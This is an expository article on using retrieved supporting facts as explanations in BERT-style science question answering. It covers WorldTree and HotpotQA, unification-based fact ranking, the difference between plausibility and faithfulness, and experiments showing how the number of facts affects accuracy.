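# Retrieved supporting facts as explanations for transformer question answering

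## What are supporting facts, and what would make an answer transparent?

In question answering, the part of AI concerned with programs that answer questions in ordinary language, a supporting fact is a sentence offered as a reason for an answer. The sentence can come from a store of general statements or from a passage, such as a paragraph of Wikipedia. Take the school science question "what is an example of a force producing heat?", whose correct answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. It comes from WorldTree, a collection of science questions for which people wrote out the facts behind each correct answer. Valentino, Thayaparan and Freitas (2020), in *Unification-based Reconstruction of Multi-hop Explanations for Science Questions*, use it as their running example, with five supporting facts:

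- A stick is a kind of object.
- Rubbing two things together means moving them against each other.
- Friction is a kind of force.
- Friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other.
- Friction raises the temperature of an object.

Together, these facts make an argument. Sticks are objects, and rubbing two of them together moves one surface against the other. This produces friction, which is a force, and friction warms the sticks.

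By 2020 researchers were giving a neural network facts like these along with the question, and they could then show the user the same facts as the explanation of the network's answer. The five sentences about sticks are true and relevant, but whether a user can learn anything from them about how the network reached its answer depends on what the network does with them.

### How an encoder chooses an answer

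The networks in this early work were transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. An encoder uses the tokens both before and after the one being updated, while the transformers behind chatbots use only the tokens before it and generate text one token at a time.

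Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced *BERT*, the best-known encoder. Because BERT outputs vectors rather than sentences, any written explanation shown with its answer must come from another source.

BERT gets its general competence from pre-training. Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, blanked out most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design but dropped the second task and trained for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16.

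A network that learns to fill gaps in that much text also learns a good deal about the world. It can more easily complete a sentence about rubbing one's hands in the cold if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, already link rubbing with warmth. Researchers call what a model has stored in its weights, rather than received as input, parametric knowledge. BERT may well contain the link between friction and heat before it receives a supporting fact.

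Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as science questions with their correct answers, and adjusts all the model's weights to suit that task. It takes much less computation than pre-training. Fine-tuning for any of the results in Devlin and colleagues' paper takes at most an hour on a single Google Cloud processor.

Their recipe for multiple choice comes from a test in which BERT had to pick the likeliest of four continuations of a sentence. They made four inputs, each holding the sentence and one continuation. A special marker stands at the start of every input, and its final vector, hᵢ for candidate i, serves as a summary of the whole input. Fine-tuning learns one further vector, w, and two formulas do the rest:

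sᵢ = w · hᵢ

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The first gives each candidate a score, and the second turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The candidate with the highest probability is the answer.

Valentino and colleagues use a close variant for science questions. BERT estimates how likely each candidate answer is to be correct, and the candidate with the highest estimate becomes the answer. In their plain version, the input contains the question and one candidate. In the other version, they also append facts found for that candidate by a retriever, a separate component that ranks facts. The network that scores the candidates is called the answer predictor, and training it on inputs that include retrieved facts is called explanation-conditioned fine-tuning.

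This calculation does not treat the facts differently from the rest of the input. The score comes from one vector, to which every input token can contribute, and fine-tuning rewards only the correct choice. Training will tend to make the network sensitive to the facts if they help it choose correctly, but when parametric knowledge or a quirk in the candidates' wording is enough, training does not push the network to use them.

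The model also scores each candidate answer without seeing the others. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, examined this restriction in later, text-generating models. The question "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" can't be answered if the only visible option is a puppy, because the answer depends on whether the other options are lizards or elephants. Borchmann used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the questions in ARC, a large set of school science questions, and estimated that 31% of the harder ones are like this. When the prompt listed all the options, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the harder questions rose from 64% to 93%. Supporting facts have the same limit, since facts retrieved for one candidate can show that it is a good answer but not that it is better than the others, which some questions require.

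### The question sets behind the early work

In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) wrote explanations for 1,680 elementary-school science questions from American exams, each with four options. They kept the facts in a shared store of 4,950 table rows, each of which also reads as a plain sentence. One fact can therefore appear in many explanations, and the fact that an animal is a kind of organism appears in 89. The gold explanation for a question is the set of facts that annotators marked as justifying the correct answer, and in WorldTree it has 6.3 facts on average. A second version of the corpus has about 9,000 facts. Its explanations range from 1 to 16 facts and again average six, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021).

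The explanations have six facts partly because of the reader the annotators had in mind. Jansen and colleagues chose a level of detail somewhere between that of a five-year-old and first principles. Their example asks which feature best helps a tree survive a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. A teacher may need only the fact that bark protects the tree, while a small child also needs to hear that fire harms trees and that a tree is a living thing. The annotation rules also required every sentence to share a word with the question, the answer or another sentence. To meet this rule, annotators had to include what Jansen and colleagues call "lexical glue", sentences such as "to add means to increase". The fact about rubbing in the friction example is one of these. A gold explanation therefore records what people thought a certain kind of reader would need, and there is no particular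 reason to expect a network to need the same six facts.

WorldTree's questions are part of ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of 7,787 questions that Clark, Cowhey and colleagues assembled at the Allen Institute for AI and described in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018). The Challenge set contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong, and the other 5,197 make up the Easy set. One program searched a huge body of web text for a sentence that matched the question plus a candidate answer. The other measured how often words from the question occur near words from the candidate. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" went into the Easy set because many sentences on the web mention barometers and pressure together. "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" went into the Challenge set. The answer is luster, but "mineral"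 often appears near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

The Challenge set collects questions on which word matching fails. That made it attractive for testing supporting facts, but also risky. A retriever that relies on shared words will return distractors, which are facts that share words with the question but do not help to answer it.

In 2018, the neural models that Clark and colleagues tried did not score significantly better than chance on the Challenge set. The set is no longer hard for models. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the small open model Gemma-4-E4B correctly answered 90.6% of 500 Challenge questions with no worked examples in its prompt. Researchers still use the set. The sample question in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) is about a boy named George who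 wants to warm his hands by rubbing them, and a current model very likely already has the relevant physics in its weights.

HotpotQA works differently, because the answer predictor has to find its answer in passages of text. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write about 113,000 questions, most meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs, and mark the sentences that support each answer. One question asks for the previous band of a member of the rock group Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies the member as Andrew Wood, and the paragraph on another album, *Return to Olympus*, names him as the singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer. The marked supporting facts are five sentences, three from the first paragraph and two from the second. In one version of the test, the model receives these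 two paragraphs shuffled together with eight distractor paragraphs from a word-matching search. HotpotQA is also still used, for instance in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026).

But the *Return to Olympus* paragraph also mentions that Wood was later in Mother Love Bone and that he died in 1990. A program could therefore pick out Malfunkshun from that paragraph alone, without using the three marked sentences in the other. Yang and colleagues were aware of the general problem and put 18,089 questions into a training-only group because most of them needed just one of the two paragraphs.

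### Three things "transparent" can mean

Someone who calls an answer with supporting facts transparent may mean that the reader can see what went into the model, that the reader can tell which parts of that input the answer depended on, or that the reader can follow the steps from the facts to the answer.

When a system supplies facts to the model, it can show users that part of the input, because the facts are ordinary sentences it can print. But the display can still be wrong or incomplete. For the question about sticks, Valentino and colleagues' method ranked the fact that friction raises temperature 21st, and in their experiments they passed BERT at most ten facts. A designer who displayed that fact beside BERT's answer because it belongs to the gold explanation would be showing a sentence that BERT never received. Each candidate answer also comes with its own facts, so a user who sees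 only the winning answer's facts has seen roughly a quarter of the input.

A retrieved fact can be in the input without affecting the answer. To test whether the answer depends on it, someone has to change or remove the fact and see whether the answer changes. Even then, parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in the model's weights, can make the result ambiguous. If the model still chooses the sticks after a tester deletes the fact about friction and heat, the fact may never have mattered, or the same knowledge in the weights may have made up for its absence.

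Showing that the model follows the steps is harder still. Suppose that deleting the fact lowers the score of the sticks. The model may have combined that fact with the other four into something like the argument about surfaces and friction, or it may only have associated "temperature" with "warm" and "heat" and raised the score because of those words. Deleting the fact cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but replacing it with one that has the same vocabulary and the opposite meaning might.

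Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents what led the model to its answer. A fine-tuned model might, for example, pick whichever candidate contains a word close in meaning to a word in the question. It would then pick the sticks because "warm" is close to "heat", and would do so with any five facts or with none. The user would still see the sentence about friction raising the temperature of an object beside the answer. That explanation is scientifically sound and most people would accept it, but it is unfaithful because the fact had no effect on the model's choice.

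Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

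Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Labels that people supply in advance do not help either, since they reflect what the model ought to have done. This argument applies to both WorldTree and HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues had proposed testing a model's explainability by comparing the supporting facts it selects with the ones crowd workers marked. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, as seems very likely, that comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A model could select all five marked sentences about Andrew Wood and still have taken its answer from two of them.

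## How are facts ranked and fed to the model?

Out of the thousands of facts in WorldTree's store, Valentino and colleagues gave BERT at most ten with each candidate answer. Their method for choosing those facts is simple enough to work through by hand. The whole procedure, from question to answer, has six steps:

1. Join the question and one candidate answer into a single text, called the hypothesis.
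2. Give every fact in the store a score for that hypothesis.
3. Sort the facts by score and keep the top K, where K is 3, 5 or 10.
4. Build BERT's input from a start marker, the question and candidate, a separator marker, and the K facts.
5. Run BERT and turn the final vector of the start marker into a probability that the candidate is correct.
6. Do the same for the other candidates and choose the one with the highest probability.

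The retriever carries out steps 1 to 3, and the answer predictor carries out the rest.

### How a fact gets its score

The simplest way to score a fact is to compare its words with those of the hypothesis. Valentino and colleagues tried two standard search engine formulas, TF-IDF and BM25. TF-IDF gives more weight to words in a text that few other texts contain, so "stick" counts for more than "kind". BM25 works similarly but also corrects for repeated words and text length. A fact's lexical relevance is the similarity between its word weights and those of the hypothesis.

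Word matching works for "a stick is a kind of object", but it fails for the fact that friction raises the temperature of an object, because the question and answer about the two sticks mention neither friction nor temperature. It ranked the friction fact 1,472nd, even though that is the fact that explains the heat.

To find such facts, Valentino and colleagues looked at how people had explained similar questions. About a thousand WorldTree questions serve as training data, each with its correct answer and its gold explanation. The method picks out the 100 that most resemble the hypothesis, again by matching words. It then adds up the similarities of those whose gold explanations contain the fact. The total is the fact's unification score. For a hypothesis h and a fact f:

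us(h, f) = Σⱼ sim(h, hⱼ), over those of the 100 nearest training questions hⱼ whose gold explanations contain f

e(h, f) = λ · rs(h, f) + (1 − λ) · us(h, f)

Here us is the unification score, rs is the lexical relevance, and e is the ranking score. The term "unification" comes from the philosophers of science Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, who argued that a good explanation shows many separate phenomena to be cases of one regularity. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, covers both the planets and falling bodies on Earth. A fact that people have used to explain many questions similar to the current one probably states such a regularity.

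Valentino and colleagues set λ to 0.83 by hand because that value gave the best rankings on a separate set of development questions. A fact's relevance cannot exceed 1, but its unification score can, because it is a sum over as many as 100 questions. A λ of 0.83 therefore does not mean that lexical relevance makes up 83% of a fact's score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an abstract fact has a lexical relevance of 0.05 and appears in the gold explanations of three neighbouring questions with similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Its unification score is the sum of those similarities, 1.1, and its total score is 0.83 × 0.05 + 0.17 × 1.1 = 0.2285. A distractor that shares a word or two with the question might have a relevance of 0.25. If it appears in none of the neighbours' explanations, its total is 0.83 × 0.25 = 0.2075, so the abstract fact ranks above it.

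In the real case of the two sticks, the nearest training questions included one about the energy produced by rubbing sandpaper on wood and another asking which force produces heat. Using these questions moved the friction fact from 1,472nd place to 21st. Valentino and colleagues show two more cases. A fact about rising water and aquatic animals rose from 198th to 57th for a question about floods, and a fact about gravity rose from 36th to 2nd for a question about a bouncing ball. Of the three facts, only the one about gravity ended up among the ten that BERT could receive.

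The unification score also depends on precedent, so a fact that appears in no training explanation scores zero for every question. In *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions*, D'Souza, Mulang' and Auer (2021) counted 964 different facts in the gold explanations of the development questions, only 589 of which also appear in the training explanations. The retriever can rank the other 39% only by shared words.

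### Semantic drift

A retriever could also reach the friction fact through other facts. "Friction is a kind of force" shares the word "force" with the question, and the word "friction" then leads to the fact about temperature. Researchers call each step a hop and call reasoning that combines several facts multi-hop inference.

Shared words are an unreliable guide, though. Jansen and Ustalov (2019) illustrate this in *TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration*. "A fly is a kind of insect" and "an insect has six legs" share the word "insect", and together they help answer a question about identifying insects. "A tree is a kind of living thing" and "trees require sunlight to survive" share the word "tree", but they don't help decide which adaptation protects a tree from the heat of a forest fire. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, a chain of facts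 about whether apples are fruit includes a sentence about Apple computers.

Semantic drift is the tendency of a chain of facts to wander from the question, and each hop makes it more likely. According to Jansen and Ustalov, systems typically gained between 1% and 5% in performance from combining two facts and sometimes a little from combining three, but performance fell as they added more. WorldTree's explanations average six facts, so drift is a serious obstacle.

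Valentino and colleagues' method avoids hops. It scores each fact separately against the hypothesis, and it finds the friction fact because an annotator had connected friction to a similar question. But it does not check whether the chosen facts fit together. Cartuyvels, Spinks and Moens (2020), in *Autoregressive Reasoning over Chains of Facts with Transformers*, explain why this matters with the question about George, who warms his hands by rubbing them. It asks which skin surface produces the most heat, and the answer is dry palms. One of the relevant facts is that friction increases as an object gets drier. Someone who did not know that friction produces heat would have no reason to prefer this fact to one about any other property that changes with moisture. A method that scores facts separately cannot take this dependence into account.

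### The explanation regeneration task

In 2019 Jansen and Ustalov ran a public competition, or shared task, to find out how well programs could recover WorldTree's gold explanations. They called the task explanation regeneration. A program receives a question together with its correct answer and has to rank every fact in the store, with the gold facts as near the top as possible. The measure for one question is average precision:

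AP = (1/G) · Σᵢ i / rᵢ

G is the number of gold facts, and rᵢ is the rank of the i-th gold fact from the top of the list. A ranking with all the gold facts at the top scores 1. Mean average precision (MAP) is the average of this score over all questions, and most papers multiply it by 100.

Jansen and Ustalov illustrate this with a student who leaves an ice cube on a plate in the sun and finds only water ten minutes later. The question asks which process caused the change, and the answer is melting. The gold explanation has 11 facts, which a simple word-matching program ranked 1, 7, 18, 53, 102, 384, 408, 858, 860, 3,778 and 3,956. The average precision is the sum 1/1 + 2/7 + 3/18 and so on, divided by 11, which comes to 0.149.

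About three-fifths of that score comes from the top-ranked fact, "melting is a kind of process", which does little to explain why ice melts in the sun. The top twenty also include the melting point of iron and the fact that plate tectonics is a kind of process, presumably because the question describes an ice cube on a plate. An answer predictor given the top ten would receive two gold facts and eight others.

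*Chains-of-Reasoning at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (Das, Godbole and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning system, which reached a MAP of 56.3 on the test questions. The team trained one BERT model to judge single facts and another to judge chains of up to two facts, then combined the two. Valentino and colleagues later reached 50.8 by combining a BM25 score with a unification score. BM25 alone reached 43.0, and the unification score alone reached 22.9.

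Valentino and colleagues estimated that the winning system needed about 10 hours on a graphics processor to rank facts for the 1,240 test questions, while their own unification method took about 30 seconds without one. A BERT ranker of this kind processes the question together with each fact or chain of facts, so it runs thousands of times per question. The unification method needs only word weights and a lookup of past explanations.

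BERT did not guarantee a good ranking either. *ASU at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (Banerjee, 2019) used pre-trained language models to rank and then re-rank the facts, and took second place with a MAP of 41.3. On these figures, plain BM25 would have beaten that system. *Red Dragon AI at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (Chia, Witteveen and Andrews, 2019) got 47.7 from a BERT re-ranker after the deadline and 45.8 from a version of BM25 that adds each fact it finds to the query.

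Unification helped most with facts about causes, processes and if-then conditions, raising their MAP on the development questions from 24.8 to 36.8. For gold facts that share no content word with the question or answer, it raised the MAP only from 7.1 to 11.2, so most facts like the one about friction still rank far down the list.

These scores somewhat understate the quality of the rankings, because a fact can be relevant without being in the gold explanation. For *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, experienced science teachers rated the facts that two models had ranked highest for each question. They found 80,600 relevant facts that the gold explanations lacked, or about 18 per question. Counting every fact that the teachers considered at least a useful detail raised the MAP of a RoBERTa-based ranker from 57 to 68.

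The choice of labels can change which ranker scores higher. A BERT ranker trained on the teachers' ratings scored 49 MAP on the gold explanations, compared with 57 for the RoBERTa ranker, but it scored 63 to RoBERTa's 61 when only the facts that the teachers rated as important or core counted as correct. A difference of a few points in MAP is therefore weak evidence that one system finds better explanations than another.

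Kalyan (2021), in *Textgraphs-15 Shared Task System Description*, reports that the organisers accordingly scored the 2021 competition with the expert ratings and no longer asked for a single correct set of facts. Kalyan also found that a tuned, iterative BM25 was still a strong baseline. Under either scoring method, the competition measured only plausibility, because it did not include an answer predictor.

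### Choosing facts one at a time

Later rankers tried to account for how facts fit together. Cartuyvels and colleagues had BERT choose the best first fact, appended it to the question and answer, and had BERT score the remaining candidates given this longer text. The process repeats for up to nine rounds. This method is autoregressive, meaning that each choice depends on the earlier ones. In the example of George's hands, the fact about moisture can score higher once the program has chosen the fact that friction produces heat.

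To save time, Cartuyvels and colleagues scored only facts worded similarly to the question or to a fact already chosen. This still took 9.6 seconds per question.

*Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration* (Valentino, Thayaparan et al., 2021) introduced a system called SCAR that avoids most of this computation. A network based on BERT turns every fact into a vector once, in advance. When a question arrives, the network encodes only the hypothesis, and SCAR measures the similarity between the resulting vector and the stored ones. It adds this similarity to the BM25 similarity to get each fact's relevance, then combines relevance with the unification score as before, with λ now 0.89. After each round, it appends the chosen fact to the hypothesis.

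The results still show drift. On the development questions, SCAR's MAP rose from 57.1 with one round to 60.3 with four, then fell to 59.4 with six. The network's vectors alone did much worse, peaking at 42.2 with two rounds and falling to 36.6 with six. Shared words and past explanations seem to keep the chain on topic. They helped most with explanations of more than ten facts, where adding the unification score improved MAP by about 13 points.

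| Ranking method | Test MAP | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, choosing facts one at a time (2020) | 57.1 | 9.6 |
| BERT over single facts and chains (2019 winner) | 56.3 | about 29 |
| SCAR (2021) | 56.2 | 0.19 |
| Relevance plus unification (2020) | 50.8 | about 0.02 |
| BM25 alone | 43.0 | about 0.02 |

SCAR came within a point of the best BERT ranker in about a fiftieth of the time, and it could search a million facts in less than a second. But some of the ranking's transparency was lost. With word matching and unification scores, a developer can trace the friction fact's rank to particular words and past questions, such as the one about sandpaper. They can't do this when the score is a similarity between two vectors from a trained network.

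### Every candidate arrives with facts

The competition gave every program the correct answer. A question-answering system does not have it, so it has to run the retriever once for each candidate answer, usually four times per question. Cartuyvels and colleagues remark that finding facts from the question alone could be very useful, since one could then infer the answer from them, but they kept to the rules of the task. The MAP scores above therefore cover only the facts retrieved for correct answers, not what the same retriever finds for the three wrong ones.

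The method keeps the top K facts however low their scores are, so a wrong candidate answer gets as many facts as the right one. These facts can also be quite convincing, because the store contains general statements of school science and the unification score is higher for those that people have already used to explain correct answers to similar questions.

*Case-based Abductive Natural Language Inference* (Valentino, Thayaparan and Freitas, 2020) gives examples from a related system that ranks facts similarly but chooses the candidate answer whose explanation scores highest. One question asks what force makes Jeannie's soccer ball roll down a hill. The system answered friction instead of gravity, and the main fact in its explanation was that friction counters the motion of two objects whose surfaces touch. The same fact appears in its explanation for a question about what helps stop a child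 from slipping on ice, where friction is the right answer. The fact is true in both cases, and a user who did not know the physics could not use it to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

Checking the facts against the gold explanation would not reliably show whether an answer was right. When the system's answer was wrong, the main fact still belonged to the gold explanation 31.71% of the time. In one such case, the question was what would best help Beryl identify a rock. The system chose the rock's size over its minerals, with the explanation that size is a property and properties can help identify things. When the answer was right, the main fact was missing from the gold explanation 18.75% of the time, although some of those facts were reasonable alternatives.

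In the pipeline with BERT, Valentino and colleagues fine-tuned BERT as the answer predictor. It labels each combination of question, candidate answer and facts as correct or incorrect, so the four candidates' probabilities need not add up to one. The input contains the text of the facts, but not their scores or the past questions used to rank them. BERT therefore gets no direct indication of whether a fact ranked first by a wide margin or barely made the top K.

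The ranking is also complete before BERT starts. It depends only on word weights and on explanations that people wrote for other questions. If a developer replaced BERT with RoBERTa, each candidate would keep the same facts, but the new model might choose a different candidate, and the user would then see that candidate's facts. BERT may have used the facts, but they can't be a record of its reasoning.

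## Do added facts improve accuracy?

Valentino and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two standard versions (110 million weights), on WorldTree's questions with and without retrieved facts. Without facts, it answered 41.78% of the test questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy rose to 51.62% when each candidate answer came with the three facts their method ranked highest.

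Larger numbers of facts did less good, and ten facts chosen by word matching alone did harm:

| Facts per candidate | Ranking method | Easy (%) | Challenge (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.54 | 26.28 | 41.78 |
| 3 | BM25 | 53.20 | 40.97 | 49.39 |
| 5 | BM25 | 54.36 | 38.14 | 49.31 |
| 10 | BM25 | 32.71 | 29.63 | 31.75 |
| 3 | BM25 plus unification | 55.46 | 41.97 | 51.62 |
| 5 | BM25 plus unification | 54.48 | 39.43 | 50.12 |
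| 10 | BM25 plus unification | 48.66 | 37.37 | 45.14 |

Challenge questions make up only about 30% of the test set but account for about half of the gain. Without added facts, BERT-base was barely better than guessing on these questions. BM25 helped this much even though the Challenge set consists of questions on which word matching had failed. Those failures occurred with a huge body of web text. WorldTree's store is small, and annotators wrote it to explain questions like these, so a sentence that shares words with the question is much more likely to be useful.

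Valentino and colleagues link the decline in accuracy at ten facts to falling precision, the share of retrieved facts that belong to the gold explanation. Gold explanations average six facts, so even with a perfect ranking, about four of the ten retrieved facts would fall outside the gold explanation.

A different sample of test questions would have given slightly different percentages. The typical size of this chance variation is the standard error, which for an accuracy p on n questions is:

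SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p near 0.5 and about 1,240 test questions, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. For the difference between two models, it is about 2 points if their chance variations are independent. Adding facts raised accuracy by 9.84 points, almost five times as much. The 2.23-point difference between the two ranking methods at three facts could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a few facts help, but little evidence that unification picks better ones than BM25. At ten facts, the methods differ by 13 points, which is too much for sampling error, although one bad training run could have produced it.

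Accuracy also depends partly on the random seed, which fixes the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. Valentino and colleagues list only one seed, 42. In *Encoding Explanatory Knowledge for Zero-shot Science Question Answering*, Zhou, Valentino and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base five times on a later version of WorldTree, and its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.87 points. Variation of that size is too small to cast doubt on a ten-point gain, but it makes the two-point difference even less informative.

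### Why other experiments disagree

The same group at the University of Manchester repeated the comparison in several other papers, with results in both directions.

In *ExplanationLP*, Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2020) gave each candidate answer between 20 and 50 facts. Half were scientific statements from WorldTree, and half were synonyms and "is a kind of" statements from ConceptNet, a large store of everyday knowledge. BERT-base's accuracy fell from 44.56% without facts to 42.14% with 20 facts when unification ranked the scientific ones, and to 31.84% with 30.

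The small loss at 20 facts is the net result of two larger changes. Accuracy rose from 28.75% to 37.80% on the 313 Challenge questions and fell from 51.04% to 44.10% on the 764 Easy questions. This may be because BERT-base already answered about half of the Easy questions correctly, so distractors could spoil many correct answers, while its accuracy on the Challenge questions was so low that distractors could do little harm.

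*Diff-Explainer* (Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues, 2021) used a larger version of WorldTree, with 4,400 questions, and over 100,000 statements from ConceptNet. Its retriever compared sentence vectors and was trained on gold explanations. The study tested 14 values of K, the number of facts per candidate, from 1 to 100, and reported the best result for each model. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 45.43% without facts to 58.06%, and that of BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, rose from 49.63% to 59.32%. Accuracy began to decline for both models beyond five facts, and BERT-large dropped from 56.61% to 30.26% when K reached ten.

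In their case-based paper, Valentino and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, which scored 50.20% without facts and 63.48% with the facts their own system selected. With facts retrieved by BM25, which matches words, it scored 61.23% using three facts and 57.06% using one. A single BM25 fact per candidate therefore gave more than half of the total improvement.

| Experiment | Answer predictor | Facts per candidate | Without facts (%) | With facts (%) |
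|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valentino and colleagues, unification | BERT-base | 3 | 41.78 | 51.62 |
| Thayaparan and colleagues, ExplanationLP | BERT-base | 20 | 44.56 | 42.14 |
| Thayaparan and colleagues, ExplanationLP | BERT-base | 30 | 44.56 | 31.84 |
| Thayaparan and colleagues, Diff-Explainer | BERT-base | best K | 45.43 | 58.06 |
| Thayaparan and colleagues, Diff-Explainer | BERT-large | 10 | 49.63 | 30.26 |
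| Valentino and colleagues, case-based | RoBERTa-large | 3, from BM25 | 50.20 | 61.23 |

The number of facts added explains most of the disagreement. Adding a small set of facts raised accuracy by about 6 to 13 points in every setting for which these papers give figures. In the ExplanationLP experiments, which added at least 20 facts, every version of BERT scored lower overall with the facts than without them.

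K counts different kinds of facts in different papers, though. Ten facts from WorldTree's own store are all school science, while half of the 20 facts in ExplanationLP are dictionary-like statements from ConceptNet, many of which will share a word with the question without helping to answer it. The test questions and training settings also vary, and BERT-base's score without any facts ranges from 41.78% to 45.43%, so a score with facts from one paper can't be fairly compared with a score without facts from another. Picking the best of 14 values of K, as the Diff-Explainer paper did, also inflates the result somewhat, because the best score will usually have benefited from chance.

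The amount of training data probably matters too. ExplanationLP's experiments used 987 training questions, and the case-based paper used about a thousand. The answer predictor had to learn both some science and which supplied sentences to ignore from these questions. A thousand examples may be enough to learn to use three mostly relevant sentences, but far too few to learn to find three useful ones among 30.

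### Distraction or failed training?

Some of the lowest scores may reflect failed training rather than distraction. With 30, 40 and 50 facts from the unification method, Thayaparan and colleagues got 27.39%, 24.88% and 26.55% from BERT-large. These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, where the standard error on 1,077 questions is 1.3 points. BERT-large had scored 47.26% without facts, and even a badly distracted model should keep some of that ability. The drop to chance suggests that the model learned nothing in training.

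Large encoders are prone to failed fine-tuning runs. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, repeated the same fine-tuning with many random seeds and found that some runs ended no better than always giving the most common label. The cause was vanishing gradients. A gradient measures how the model's error would change if a weight changed, and training uses it to adjust that weight. In the failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers were close to zero, so those layers hardly changed and the error on the training examples did not fall.

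When Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each, many more training runs failed. The failures almost disappeared when they kept the 1,000 examples but trained for as many steps as on the full data, so the cause was too few steps rather than too few examples. Making smaller adjustments early in training, when large ones can do lasting damage, also helped.

A failed run on WorldTree would be about as accurate as guessing. Three of every four question-candidate pairs are labeled "incorrect", so a model that learned only the most common label would reject all four candidates with nearly the same probability. The candidate it rated most likely to be correct would be right about a quarter of the time.

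Unstable training fits BERT-large's results better than BERT-base's. Mosbach and colleagues found no such instability in BERT-base, and its score of 31.75% with ten BM25 facts is more than five standard errors above chance. BERT-base had therefore learned something, so distraction or overfitting is more likely. Overfitting means that a model picks up details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Thayaparan and colleagues suggest it as the cause of BERT-large's drop to 30.26% in the Diff-Explainer experiments. Test accuracy alone cannot distinguish a failed run from an overfitted one. The error on the training questions would help, because it stays high in a failed run and becomes low in an overfitted one.

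The milder declines are better evidence of distraction than the collapses. BERT-base's accuracy fell from 51.62% with three facts to 45.14% with ten, a drop too large to be sampling error, and both scores are far above chance. Useful information can remain among the distractors. With 30 facts per candidate from the same retriever, Thayaparan and colleagues' constraint solver reached 56.36%, while BERT-base scored 31.84%.

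### When can explanations help at all?

WorldTree is a favourable case. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, examined the question more generally and found that explanations often bring no gain. They start from a standard description of training as a search for the most probable weights, θ, given a set of inputs X and their correct labels Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

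On the right are a term for how well the weights predict the labels from the inputs, and a prior, p(θ), which favours some weights over others before training sees any examples. An explanation can enter at three points:

- **As a target**, it joins Y, and the model learns to produce the explanation as well as the label.
- **As an input**, it joins X, and the model receives it together with the question.
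- **As a prior**, it shapes p(θ). For instance, a developer might penalise a model for relying on words that the explanation does not mention.

Explanation-conditioned fine-tuning uses explanations as inputs. Hase and Bansal also consider this their most promising role. In the studies they reviewed, training models to write explanations as well as answers had not made the answers more accurate. They find it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to produce coherent explanations without affecting its performance at the task.

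Explanations as inputs carry the risk of label leakage, which happens when an explanation gives the answer away. People who explain why an answer is correct tend to state it. A model that receives their explanation can copy the answer, and what looks like better reasoning is really the work of the human annotator. Hase and Bansal therefore never gave the model the explanation for the example at hand. Their retriever searched the explanations that people had written for other training examples, and the answer predictor combined the results:

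p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) · p(e | x)

The input is x, a possible label is y, and a retrieved explanation is e. The retriever computes p(e | x), the weight given to each explanation, and the answer predictor computes p(y | x, e). The two could be trained together, whereas Valentino and colleagues fixed the ranking before training BERT.

Hase and Bansal first tried this on an artificial task in which they knew exactly what an explanation contributed. Each input is a row of 20 numbers, such as one beginning 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40. The first number, 962, is an index that points to two pairs of numbers, (80, 40) and (17, 27). The second number selects the pair that determines the label. Here it is 1, so the label depends on whether the row contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation is the list 962, 80, 40, 17, 27. There were 500 indexes, with only ten training rows for each.

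RoBERTa-base could in principle memorise which pairs belong to which index, but with 5,000 training rows and no explanations it scored below 65%, where guessing gives 50%. With retrieved explanations, it scored above 95%. Without them, ten times as many training rows raised accuracy only to about 87%.

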